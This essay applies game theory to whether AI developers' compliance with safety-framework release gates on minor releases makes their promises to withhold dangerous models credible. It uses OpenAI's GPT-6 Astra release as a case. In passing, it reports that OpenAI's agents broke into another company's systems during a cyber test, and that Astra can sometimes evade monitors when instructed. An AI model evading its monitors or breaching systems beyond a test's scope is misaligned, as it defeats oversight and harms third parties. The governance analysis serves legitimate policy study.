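# Whether following safety procedures in low-stakes AI releases makes promises about dangerous releases credible

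## Release gates, safety frameworks and what it means to believe them

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish rules for deciding when a model is safe enough to release. These rules, called a safety framework, set out which capabilities in a model trigger which safeguards. A release gate is any step the rules require before the developer releases a model or uses it internally. It may be a test, a safeguard, a document or a sign-off. In most frameworks, the developer also promises to hold back a model that proves too dangerous if the safeguards are not ready.

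Outsiders cannot easily check that promise beforehand. Very dangerous models have been rare, and the promise may first be seriously tested on a model that would do great harm if the developer broke its word. Ordinary releases come every few weeks, and outsiders can see at least part of how the developer handles each one. If a developer keeps its rules on ordinary releases, is that a good reason to believe its promises about dangerous ones?

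### What a safety framework contains

The AI developer Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish policies of this kind, and four joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve that had done so by December 2025. It was published by METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities and helped devise the idea of such policies. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies and for halting development in eight.

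*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) names the four parts of a typical framework: risk identification, assessment, mitigation and governance. The developer works out how a model could lead to catastrophe, tests whether the model has the capabilities this would require, sets safeguards for each level of capability, and arranges for its own staff to follow the framework. A threshold is the level at which the framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. As METR's policy director, Painter (2025), points out in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, this conditional form is attractive partly because people who think dangerous capabilities are far off have no reason to object to a rule that requires nothing of the developer until those capabilities appear.

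OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold would significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company must have sufficient safeguards before it deploys such a model. A model at the Critical threshold would create an unprecedented kind of threat, and the safeguards must also be in place during development.

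OpenAI staff put every covered model through automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. This goes to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, which can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper investigation. If it has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report that covers how the model could cause harm, the protection against each kind of harm, the evidence that the protection works, and the risk that remains. The group then recommends release, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards insufficient. Its role is advisory. OpenAI's leadership, which also answers for what a delay costs the business, makes the decision, with oversight from a committee of the board.

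### One model at the gate

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the first model OpenAI placed at the Critical level. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026), OpenAI announced that after several days of internal tests it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

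Eleven days later OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Monitoring the models took roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Not all of the delay and extra computing was due to the gate, because OpenAI was also repairing its defences after its agents had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a cyber test.

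OpenAI published the test results and its verdict on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have been in Astra's training data, staff built a second test from 20 more recent flaws, and Astra far outdid its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on that as well. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In trials led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser, and it gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. It also described new safeguards. In a test of attempts to trick the model into cyber misuse, new training raised the share of requests Astra refused to 91.5%, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also added monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions and limited access to the most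 advanced cyber functions. With these safeguards in place, OpenAI judged the remaining risk low enough for release.

OpenAI released Astra two days later, along with the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests and safeguards. The card's summary, *Safety overview* (2026), reports the unwelcome finding that Astra can sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers instruct it to.

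Nearly everything in this story comes from OpenAI. Outsiders can see that the company delayed a valuable product, which gives its promises some credibility, but they will find it harder to establish that it did what its rule required. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promised to halt further development of a model with Critical cyber capabilities until it had specified matching safeguards. In August 2026, it paused some of the work and continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls. Whether that satisfied the rule depends on when OpenAI specified those safeguards.

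### Where low stakes end

A low-stakes release, such as a minor update or a small model, is likely to do little harm even if the developer skips the gate. A high-stakes release could cause catastrophic harm if the safeguards fail, and delaying it would hurt the developer's business. Delaying a harmless update may also hurt the business if a rival is about to launch something better. A developer's temptation is what it would gain at a given moment by breaking its rule, and this can be large even for a minor release.

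Developers do not send every release through the full procedure, and their rules do not require it. OpenAI applies its framework to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses. This includes every frontier model it plans to release externally and incremental updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability. A model derived from one below the High threshold ordinarily needs nothing more. So a small release can go out without a full review and still comply. A release is an exception if it does not meet the rule as written. OpenAI also documents some of its follow-on releases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) reports new safety tests for an October update to two existing models, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published later that month, covers another model, GPT-6.1 Terra.

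The word "unexpectedly" causes difficulty because a developer learns how dangerous a model is partly by running the gate. OpenAI treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways of drawing out its abilities. Painter adds that the usual argument for releasing a model has been that it can't do the dangerous thing, and that this argument gets harder to make as models improve. His example was a set of AI research tasks that took human specialists eight hours. By early 2025, AI agents did about as well on them as the specialists had done after two hours. Anthropic (2026) had the same difficulty with Claude Opus 4.6 in February of that year. It judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but called the judgement more subjective than it would like and still published a report on the risk of sabotage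 by the model.

A developer cannot test only its dangerous releases, because it needs the tests to find out which releases are dangerous. If it skips the tests because it considers a model minor, it is assuming that the model is safe without checking.

### Who has to believe the promise

Credibility is the probability that outsiders assign to a developer's keeping its promise when keeping it is costly. The condition at the end does most of the work. Suppose that nine releases in ten cost nothing to put through the gate and that the developer always complies with those, while at the tenth, costly one it complies with a probability of 20%. It will then keep its rules 92% of the time on average, and an audience that knew all this would still put its credibility at 20%. (Alaga and colleagues use the same word for something else, the likelihood that a framework would keep risks acceptable if the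 company adhered to it.)

Different audiences may assign different probabilities to a developer keeping its safety promises, and they use those probabilities differently. OpenAI wants the trust of the public, governments and its industry peers. Customers and employees are also relevant audiences.

Whether rival developers believe each other's safety promises can decide whether any of them holds back. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic declines to commit to the industry-wide measures alone, but commits to following them where it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. A rival's promise to follow them would therefore lead Anthropic to hold back only if the promise were credible.

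A government that believes a developer's safety promises can leave more to the developer's judgement, but otherwise it will want inspectors, penalties or a veto. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have already built on developers' safety frameworks, and California now requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. OpenAI (2026) has since published a separate document on how its practices fit such laws, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

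Whether people believe a safety framework affects how a company budgets and how its customers plan. Painter has seen frameworks draw staff and money into security and safety work, because managers realise that this work could one day delay the next model. Managers who expect the company to waive the rule don't have this reason to hire. A customer that believes a developer would hold back a dangerous model should allow for late deliveries and restricted functions, both of which happened with Astra. If it doesn't believe this, it has more reason to test the models itself.

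Members of the public act on the promise as they understood it, whatever the text allows, when they decide whom to work for, whom to defend and what laws to demand. After Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises that many people had relied on in important decisions. A commenter on the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees describing the old policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, granted in his own post of the same name that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible for that impression.

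### From past conduct to future conduct

Three questions about a framework are easy to confuse: whether the rule is adequate, whether the developer has followed it, and whether the developer will follow it when doing so is against its interests. Alaga and colleagues similarly distinguish a framework's effectiveness from the company's adherence to it. They also consider assurance, meaning whether outsiders can establish either.

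A good answer to one of these questions doesn't guarantee a good answer to the others. METR found no condition for halting deployment or development in the framework of Cohere, a developer of models for businesses, so even a perfect record of following it would not show whether Cohere would hold back a dangerous model. A developer can also break a rule with almost no danger. Anthropic reported, among other lapses in its first year under its policy, that it had finished one round of tests three days late. And a company might follow an excellent rule for years, then drop it the first time a competitor pulls ahead. Past adherence matters to outsiders mainly as evidence of whether a company would abandon its rules under such pressure, and what follows is about how good that evidence is.

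The strongest form of the claim is that if a developer puts every covered release through its gate where others can check, even when skipping the gate would hurt nobody, each audience has good reason to think the developer more likely to hold back a dangerous model, even at a great loss to itself. On this view, making exceptions for minor releases removes that reason, because only minor releases are frequent enough to build a record before a dangerous model arrives. Nobody knows for certain beforehand which releases are minor, so a developer that habitually waives the rule for "minor" ones is also free to call the next model minor when it most wants to.

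Following a safety procedure is easy when it requires no sacrifice. A developer's record in low-stakes releases therefore makes its promises about dangerous ones credible only if something connects the two cases, and there are three possible connections.

A developer may follow safety procedures on low-stakes releases because it fears losing trust. If audiences such as regulators or customers treat any breach as a sign of how it will behave later, skipping a step on a small update loses it trust it will need. The same fear might keep it from breaking procedure on a dangerous release, if it values future trust more than the release.

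A developer's conduct may also be evidence of its character. Outsiders do not know whether a developer is committed, meaning it would keep its rule even against its own interests, or opportunistic, meaning it would keep the rule only when that served its interests. Each time the developer complies, outsiders can become more confident that it is committed, but only if an opportunistic developer might not have complied in the same situation.

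Practice could also make a company more likely to follow its procedures for a dangerous release, even if nobody were watching. A company that runs its release gate often will have trained people, working tests and reusable safeguards, which make the gate less burdensome when a dangerous model comes along. OpenAI expects most of its deployments to need few new safeguards, and it built Astra's cyber protections on the ones it had strengthened at each launch since February. How much this practice helps depends on how closely the routine for a small update resembles the procedures for a model like Astra, which included stopping training runs for weeks.

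## Why a sincere promise may be broken, and when fear of losing trust prevents it

A developer can sincerely promise to hold back a dangerous model and still find, once the model is ready, that releasing it is the better choice. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent because it is the best plan when announced but no longer the best for whoever made it when it has to be carried out. Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed how governments get into this position in *Rules Rather than Discretion*.

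### Time inconsistency

One of their examples is a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody live there, so it announces that it will never pay for dams and levees. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But they know that once houses stand on the plain, the government will prefer protecting them to letting them flood. So they build, and the army's engineers then build the dams and levees. The government ends up with houses it didn't want and the expense of protecting them, although its aims never changed and nobody misunderstood them.

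Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if, at every date, it is the best choice from then on, taking earlier decisions as given. Taking them as given ignores the policy's effect on them. The government's policy for next year influences where people build this year, but by next year they have already built, and a government that chooses afresh has no reason to consider that influence. Patents raise the same problem. The promise of a monopoly encourages people to invent things, but once an invention exists, society would gain from letting everyone copy it, so a government that always did what was best at the time would cancel every patent.

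None of this depends on bad motives. Kydland and Prescott assume a policymaker who understands the effects of every policy and wants only what society wants. They stress that the case against discretion is not that policymakers are "stupid or evil".

An AI developer also gets much of the benefit of its promise early. By the time a dangerous model is ready, employees, customers and legislators have already acted on the promise. Breaking it can lose the developer their future cooperation but not what they have already given, while keeping it means an expensive delay. The developer's incentives are also worse than those of Kydland and Prescott's policymaker, because it would collect the profit from a dangerous release and suffer only part of the harm.

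Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules, so that everyone notices a deviation, and institutions that make the rules slow to change. They suggested, for example, that Congress could legislate monetary rules that take effect only after two years. A developer can write a simple safety framework, but it can usually rewrite the framework too. Unless it hands the decision to somebody else, its main reason to keep its word is the fear of losing trust.

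### How strict a rule reputation can enforce

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, worked out how much that fear can achieve. In their model, a central bank chooses the inflation rate π in each period, after the public has formed an expectation πᵉ. The bank wants to minimise this loss:

loss = ½aπ² − b(π − πᵉ)

The number a measures how costly inflation is, and b measures the gain from inflation above what people expected. Such inflation can lower unemployment for a time, and it reduces the real value of the government's debt.

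Suppose first that the bank chooses freely. The public's expectation is already fixed, so raising inflation slightly adds to the cost at a rate of aπ and to the benefit at a rate of b. The bank raises inflation until aπ = b, which gives π = b/a. But the public can work this out too and expects b/a from the start. Nobody is surprised, so the benefit disappears and the bank is left with a loss of b²/(2a).

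Now suppose a binding rule fixes inflation in advance. Actual and expected inflation are then equal, so the surprise term is zero and the loss is ½aπ². The best rule is zero inflation, which gives a loss of zero. A bank that chooses freely has higher inflation and no less unemployment.

If the rule isn't binding, however, the bank can wait until people expect zero and then choose b/a. It gets the full benefit of the surprise, and its loss is −b²/2a, which is lower than if it had kept the rule. With a = 1 and b = 10, the possibilities are as follows.

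| What the bank does | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks a zero-inflation rule that people believe | 0 | 10 | −50 |
| Keeps the zero-inflation rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chooses freely, as people foresee | 10 | 10 | 50 |

Reputation matters because the bank faces the same choice again in the next period. Barro and Gordon assume that after a breach, the public expects the free-choice rate for one period and then trusts the bank again. If the bank breaks the zero-inflation rule, it gains b²/2a now and loses b²/2a one period later. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of one unit in the next period. Since δ is less than 1, the later loss is always worth less today than the immediate gain. At δ = 0.9, the bank gains 50 and loses 45 in today's value, so it breaks the rule, and a public that understands this never believes the rule.

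A less ambitious rule can survive. If the bank promises a positive inflation rate π*, it has less to gain from a surprise:

temptation = ½a(b/a − π*)²

It also has less to lose, because the promised outcome is closer to the one it would get without trust:

punishment = ½aδ[(b/a)² − π*²]

As π* rises from zero, the temptation at first shrinks faster than the punishment. The best rule that people can believe is the lowest π* at which the punishment matches the temptation. Setting them equal and dividing both sides by ½a(b/a − π*) gives b/a − π* = δ(b/a + π*), and therefore

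π* = (b/a)(1 − δ)/(1 + δ).

With b/a at 10, the lowest inflation a patient bank (δ = 0.9) can credibly promise is about 0.5, while the lowest an impatient one (δ = 0.5) can credibly promise is 3.3. Fear of losing trust therefore supports a rule, but a weaker one than the ideal of zero inflation. A bank that promises zero does worse than one that promises 0.5, because nobody believes the promise and inflation ends up at 10.

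How much weaker the rule must be depends on how long the public distrusts the bank after a breach. If the distrust were permanent, the punishment at δ = 0.9 would be 450 instead of 45, and the bank could credibly promise zero. In the basic model, harsher punishment always helps, because a bank that keeps its rule never suffers it. Barro and Gordon add that if people can't tell a breach from bad luck, they will sometimes punish an honest bank, and permanent distrust may then do more harm than good. They could not satisfactorily predict which punishment a real public would choose.

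### The most a gate can cost

The same comparison applies to a release gate. Let c be what the developer would gain by skipping the gate: the sales and the lead over rivals that it would lose by waiting, minus any harm that it would itself suffer from an unsafe release. Let V be the value to the developer, in each period, of being trusted, after subtracting the routine costs of keeping its rules. If one breach ends that trust for good, the developer loses δV + δ²V + δ³V and so on, which adds up to δV/(1 − δ). It keeps the gate only if

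c ≤ δV/(1 − δ).

With V = 10 and δ = 0.9, the limit is 90, so the developer keeps a gate that costs 2 and skips one that costs 150.

Suppose it has already put a hundred minor releases through gates costing 2 each. It has spent 200 on compliance, more than the 150 now at stake, but it can't recover any of that by keeping the expensive gate. The cost of the delay is still 150 and the trust it could lose is still worth 90. An outsider who knew these numbers would have predicted both the hundred kept gates and the breach, and would have learned nothing from the record. (Outsiders who don't know them may learn something about what kind of developer they are dealing with, which is a separate argument.)

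Barro and Gordon's lesson about weaker rules also applies here. Suppose that delay costs the developer 10 a month and that making a certain model safe takes 15 months. A promise to wait until the model is safe then costs 150, and the developer will break it. The longest wait it would accept to keep a promise is nine months, which costs 90. But audiences may value this weaker promise less. If being trusted to wait nine months is worth only 8 per period, the most the developer will bear to keep its promise drops from 90 to 72, and it won't wait the full nine months either.

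Outsiders rarely know how much a lab would lose by delaying a release. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic study of when to release AI models, assumes that the cost of delay is specific to each lab and release and can't be observed directly. It therefore calculates results for a range of costs instead of estimating one.

The cost also varies from release to release, and the highest cost determines whether the promise holds. *Multilateral Interactions Improve Cooperation Under Random Fluctuations* (Li and Powell, 2018) gives the general condition for an agreement that people support by threatening to stop cooperating: the largest gain anyone could ever make by breaking it must not exceed the future value of keeping it. If nine gates in ten cost 2 and the tenth costs 150, the developer breaks its rule at the tenth, even though the average cost of 16.8 is far below the limit of 90.

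Barro and Gordon also studied a central bank whose temptation changes over time, and their result gives reason to doubt that good conduct on minor releases will carry over to dangerous ones. Their bank should "bite the bullet" in calm periods by holding inflation below what people expect, even if this causes a recession. This builds credibility that the bank can draw on in an emergency such as a war, when surprise inflation is most useful. The corresponding safety framework would be strict about ordinary releases and lenient about the most valuable model. Citizens may well want their central bank to have that freedom in a war, but they especially want an AI developer to be strict about a dangerous and very profitable model.

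### What raises the limit

To keep a gate costing 150 at δ = 0.9, the developer would need trust worth at least 16.7 per period instead of 10. Governments could raise the value of trust by giving reliable developers more freedom, and customers could raise it by paying them more. But these benefits must depend on the developer keeping its promises. A customer who would buy the next model even after a broken promise adds nothing to V, even if they praise the developer's safety record.

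The developer can also lower the cost c, because safeguards and trained staff from earlier releases shorten the wait. But c has to fall from 150 to 90, and much of it may come from falling behind rivals, which practice with minor updates will not undo.

A more patient developer has more to lose by breaking its promise. At V = 10, it would keep the gate costing 150 if δ were at least 0.9375. But patience can fall when the developer most needs it. Barro and Gordon predict high inflation in wartime partly because governments then care less about the future, and a developer running out of money may do the same.

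The limit also depends on whether audiences carry out the punishment. If they forgive a breach after five periods, the limit falls from 90 to about 37. In Barro and Gordon's model, the public punishes a breach by expecting higher inflation, and each person gains by expecting it correctly. But customers who drop an AI developer give up a product, perhaps the best one available, and the breach has just given them a better model sooner. Employees would have to find new jobs, and legislators would have to pass a law. Some of them will decide that punishing the developer isn't worth the trouble, and a developer that anticipates this will expect to lose less than V.

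### Pooling trust from minor and dangerous releases

Trust earned on minor releases can help to enforce a promise about dangerous ones if a developer that breaks the promise risks losing trust on both. The idea comes from research on companies that compete in several markets at once. In *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, Bernheim and Whinston (1990) identified the conditions under which such companies find it easier to collude. A company that undercuts its rival in one market may face retaliation in all of them, so it has more to lose.

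Thomas (1998), in *Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information*, gives a numerical example. Two firms that sell the same product can keep prices high only if their discount factor, δ, is at least 0.5, because otherwise each would rather undercut the other today and lose the future profits. In a second market, where the discount factor is δ² (as it would be if the firms could respond only half as often), δ must be at least 0.707. If cheating in either market ends cooperation in both, the condition becomes δ + δ² ≥ 1, which holds when δ is at least 0.618. At δ = 0.65, the firms could not collude in the second market alone, but they can collude in both together, because the threat of losing future profits in the first market is stronger than needed to prevent cheating there, and the excess helps prevent cheating in the second.

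Suppose an AI developer values trust in its handling of dangerous releases at 4 per period, or 36 in total at δ = 0.9. The fear of losing that trust isn't enough to make it keep a gate that costs 50. Trust in its handling of minor releases is worth another 3 per period, or 27 in total, and the gate for a minor release costs only 2. If one breach forfeits both kinds of trust, the developer has 63 to lose. Skipping both gates at once would save only 52, so it keeps both.

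The gap closes because the developer has trust to spare on minor releases, not because of how many gates it has kept. Extra gates that nobody values make things worse. If ten more fell due at the same time, each costing 2 and earning no additional trust, the developer would skip everything to save 72.

The example also shows that outsiders must make clear that they are ready to withdraw trust over minor releases if the developer breaks its promise on a dangerous one. Withdrawing all trust over a skipped minor gate makes the developer more careful with minor releases but adds nothing to what it would lose by releasing a dangerous model. Skipping minor gates still weakens the promise about dangerous releases, because a developer that does so habitually never earns the trust worth 27. It then has only 36 to lose by skipping the gate when following it would mean giving up 50.

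Pooling therefore works only if the same people, or people who act together, value the developer's conduct at both levels. A business customer who cares whether minor updates are properly tested may keep its contract even if the company breaks a promise about biological weapons. Pooling also fails if keeping the promise about the dangerous release means giving up 70 instead of 50, because 70 is more than the 63 the developer would lose by breaking it. Once the developer breaks the promise and loses all 63, it no longer has this reason to keep its minor gates either.

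The effect varies in real markets. Eizenberg, Shilian and Blanga (2021), in *Estimating the Potential Effect of Multi-Market Contact on the Intensity of Competition*, report that earlier studies, several of them on airlines, generally found higher prices where the same companies meet in more markets. They estimated that the potential effect was small for two Israeli companies that lead the markets for both packaged hummus and instant coffee. One likely reason is that neither market gave the companies much spare enforcement to use in the other market.

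Pooling can also fail when firms have poor information. Thomas considers firms that see only their own sales and can't tell whether a bad month comes from weak demand or a rival's secret price cut. Suppose each of two markets has a one-in-four chance of a bad month, and a bad month ends cooperation there. If the firms treat the markets separately, the chance that cooperation collapses in both is 1 in 16. If a bad month in either market ends cooperation in both, that chance rises to 7 in 16. Thomas also found that linking a market where firms see everything to one where they don't may bring no gain, even though the threat of losing cooperation in the transparent market is stronger than needed to prevent cheating there. AI developers' audiences may be in a similar position, since they can check a published test for a minor update more easily than a decision about a secret model.

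Li and Powell found that a broad relationship also helps by averaging out temptation. When people deal with each other in many independent matters at once, a large temptation in one usually coincides with small ones in the others, and the average matters more than the largest. Neighbouring farmers who share water, fences and a fire brigade can sustain cooperation this way. Under Li and Powell's agreements, the parties still suspend cooperation in the rare periods when temptation is high in every matter at once. A developer has only a few important models at a time, and a race with rivals makes it more tempting to avoid delaying any of them, so the developer is likely to face such a period when its promise matters most.

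### When later trust no longer matters

The limit δV/(1 − δ) assumes that the developer will need trust indefinitely. If it needs trust for only n more periods, the limit falls to δV(1 − δⁿ)/(1 − δ). In the last period the limit is zero, so fear of losing trust no longer gives the developer a reason to keep its promise.

Game theorists call this the last-period problem, and it can spread backwards. If everyone knows which release will be the last one that matters, outsiders expect the developer to break its rule there, whatever it has done before. The developer then has no trust to protect at the previous release, so it breaks the rule there too, and so on back to the start. In Thomas's model, two firms that know how many times they will set prices never collude. The argument is weaker when nobody knows the end date. If there is a 10% chance in each period that trust will stop mattering,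 a developer with V = 10 and δ = 0.9 still has a limit of about 43.

Some people in the field expect an end of this kind fairly soon. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In its illustrative scenario, three racing labs get through this period in 18 months. If a developer with V = 10 treated each quarter as one period and expected to need nobody's trust afterwards, it would have six periods left and a limit of about 42, less than half the original 90. Gan's labs have even less to lose along the way, because the model leaves out income from customers to isolate the incentive to go faster, and the labs compete for a commercial prize that comes at the end.

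A dangerous model can also bring about the last period. Suppose the developer thinks there is an even chance that the new model will make it so rich or powerful that it no longer needs anyone's trust. The expected loss from a breach then falls from 90 to 45, which is less than the 50 the developer loses by keeping the gate, so it breaks its promise. A more capable model raises that chance and usually increases the loss from delay, and both changes make a breach more likely. Pooling doesn't help, because the developer would no longer need trust over minor releases either.

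The developer may still hold back because it fears the catastrophe itself. That fear already lowers c, and it doesn't depend on anyone watching. But Gan points out that each lab counts only its own share of the danger it creates. It ignores what its rivals would lose, and the model leaves out losses to everyone else.

### How rivals change the calculation

How much a developer loses by keeping a gate depends heavily on what rivals do during the delay, which in turn depends on whether they expect the developer to hold back.

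Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, analyse two firms that can each develop AI at any speed from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at its own steady pace. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, they won't both race forever, because a leader gains by slowing down even while its rival races. At intermediate levels of risk, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so either a race or mutual restraint can last.

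In one of their examples from this middle range, a leader that slows down alone, lets its rival catch up and then resumes racing gets a payoff of 0.3396, while racing from the start gives it 0.3448. By their formula, two firms that started level and held back together would each get 0.4. So a firm may refuse to slow down even though it would prefer that both did. If its rival believes that the firm will hold back and that a breach would set off a race, the promise can move both firms to the better outcome.

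Fudenberg and Koh show that a simple threat can sustain such restraint. Both firms hold back as long as both have done so, and they race forever once either departs from the plan. The enforcement inequality applies here too, with the rival's restraint as the value lost after a breach, so whether the threat works again depends on how patient the firms are. It also depends on detection, because a rival can respond only to what it sees. When firms develop models internally for some time before deploying them, a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before the other finds out. In the middle range of risk, and provided the danger never climbs too high, restraint survives only if that lag is short enough.

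Rivals may also respond only weakly to a promise of restraint. In Gan's model, when one lab adopts the slower pace that would be best for all three, the other two slow down only part of the way, and under other assumptions about the prize they may not slow down at all. If a common rule bound every lab, the same period would last 69 months instead of 18. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Audits might make development safer, but in Gan's model they don't reduce what each lab gains from going faster.

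A developer's position in the race also matters. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who fell behind were drawn to unsafe development because it gave them a chance to catch up, and that they responded to what their rivals did. Participants still made unsafe choices even when these carried a substantial risk to themselves. These results come from exploratory analyses of a simplified game, but they fit the inequality. A developer that followed every safety procedure while it was ahead had relatively little to lose from delay, but it may have to keep its promise after a competitor has overtaken it.

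## What a record of minor releases reveals about a developer

Outsiders who don't know what a developer stands to gain and lose can still use its record to judge what kind of developer it is. Economists call this hidden kind the developer's type. In *Lecture 9* of an MIT course, Wolitzky (2024) defines a player's reputation as its opponents' belief about its type.

A developer may have a spotless record on minor releases because it is committed to its safety procedures, or because following them has so far been in its interest. How much the record reveals about which kind of developer it is depends on how differently the two kinds would have behaved on those releases.

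### Weighing a clean record

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change in belief. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that the developer is committed divided by the probability that it isn't:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(evidence if committed) / P(evidence if opportunistic)

Suppose outsiders start with a probability of 0.30 that a developer is committed, which gives odds of about 0.43. A developer passes a gate if it does what its rules require, whether that means releasing the model or holding it back. A committed developer passes each gate with probability 0.98, since even careful staff sometimes miss a deadline. An opportunist passes with probability 0.90 when compliance requires little sacrifice and 0.50 when it requires a lot.

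| | Cheap gates | Costly gates |
|---|---|---|
| Each pass multiplies the odds by | 1.09 | 1.96 |
| Number of passes | 20 | 5 |
| Probability that the developer is committed | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| One breach multiplies the odds by | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Probability after that breach | 0.32 | 0.33 |

Complying once with a demanding safety procedure raises the odds that a developer is not an opportunist about as much as complying eight times with easy ones. After either twenty easy procedures or five demanding ones, a single breach puts outsiders almost back at their original estimate, and the developer would then need to comply with 19 more easy procedures to make up for it. If an opportunist would certainly break its promise about a dangerous model, the promise has a credibility of about 0.69 after the twenty easy procedures and 0.91 after the five demanding ones.

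These results depend heavily on the opportunist's behaviour, which outsiders have to guess. If it passes cheap gates 97% of the time instead of 90%, twenty passes raise the probability only from 0.30 to 0.34. If it copies the committed developer exactly, outsiders learn nothing from twenty passes or from two thousand. (An opportunist that never failed a cheap gate would even make a flawless record slightly suspicious. Twenty passes would lower the probability to 0.22, because a committed developer has a one-in-three chance of slipping at least once in that time.)

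Outsiders may also be unsure which of these cases applies. Suppose they think it equally likely that opportunists pass the gates on minor releases 90% of the time and that they pass exactly as often as committed developers do. Twenty passes then raise the probability to 0.42. No number of passes can raise it above 0.46, because a record long enough to rule out careless opportunists still can't distinguish careful ones from committed developers.

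The calculation also treats every pass as a separate decision. If a company's software runs the same tests automatically on each update, twenty passes may reflect one decision to set up the software, and outsiders should count them as little more than one pass.

Outsiders also need to know about a developer's ability, not just its honesty. *The Confidence Game* (2026), which models people deciding how much to delegate to AI agents, treats both as hidden traits of each agent. A developer could sincerely intend to hold back a dangerous model but lack the tests to recognise one, and outsiders could learn little about whether it has those tests from its record on harmless updates.

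### Why an opportunist may look committed for years

There is reason to expect opportunists to copy committed developers very closely. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) studies a chain store that faces a possible competitor in one town after another. If the competitor stays out, the chain earns *a*, which is more than 1. If the competitor enters, the chain can share the market and earn 0, or start a price war and lose 1. The competitor earns *b*, which is between 0 and 1, if the chain shares the market, and loses 1 − *b* if the chain fights.

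The chain faces the same last-period problem. In the last town it has no later competitors to frighten off, so it has no reason to fight. Fighting in the town before would therefore deter nobody, and the same reasoning applies back to the first town. So every competitor enters and the chain never fights, even though fighting early competitors seems like a way to frighten off later ones.

Kreps and Wilson then added a small chance that the chain is "strong", meaning it would rather fight than share even in a single town. A weak chain now has a reason to fight, because giving in would show every later competitor that it is weak. With *b* at one half, even a one-in-a-thousand chance that the chain is strong keeps competitors out as long as more than ten towns remain.

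The strong chain corresponds to a committed developer and the weak one to an opportunist. Observers learn nothing about which they face until near the end of the game, because before then a weak chain would fight just as surely as a strong one. If they begin with a probability of 0.10 that the chain is strong, the first competitor to enter is in the third-last town. A weak chain fights there with probability one third, so a fight triples the odds that the chain is strong and raises the probability to 0.25. If the next competitor also enters and the chain fights again, the probability rises to 0.50. If the chain ever gives in, the probability falls to zero and stays there.

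Milgrom and Roberts (1982) covers many of the same issues in a companion article. Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with the point that a chain may keep fighting even when every competitor knows it is weak, as long as they aren't sure that the others know. Similarly, an AI company's employees might be certain that their managers think a safety check is only for show, and still see the company complete it every time because regulators aren't certain of this.

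A very impatient opportunist is easier to spot. When *a* is 2, a weak chain with a discount factor below one third gives in at the first challenge. Patience gives a developer a stronger reason to keep its word, because it is more afraid of losing trust, but it also makes an opportunistic developer more willing to copy a trustworthy one, so a developer's record reveals less.

### Honest about small matters

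In Kreps and Wilson's model, a weak chain store gives in to entrants when few rounds of the game are left. An opportunistic developer could also follow its safety rule until breaking it is especially valuable.

In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) considers someone who must decide whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain, and who has only that person's conduct to go on. That person may be a friend, who always tells the truth, or an enemy. As Morris (2001) explains in *Political Correctness*, the enemy sometimes tells the truth to build a reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it. The enemy can be honest about small matters, where lying would gain little, so that the victim will believe a lie about a large one.

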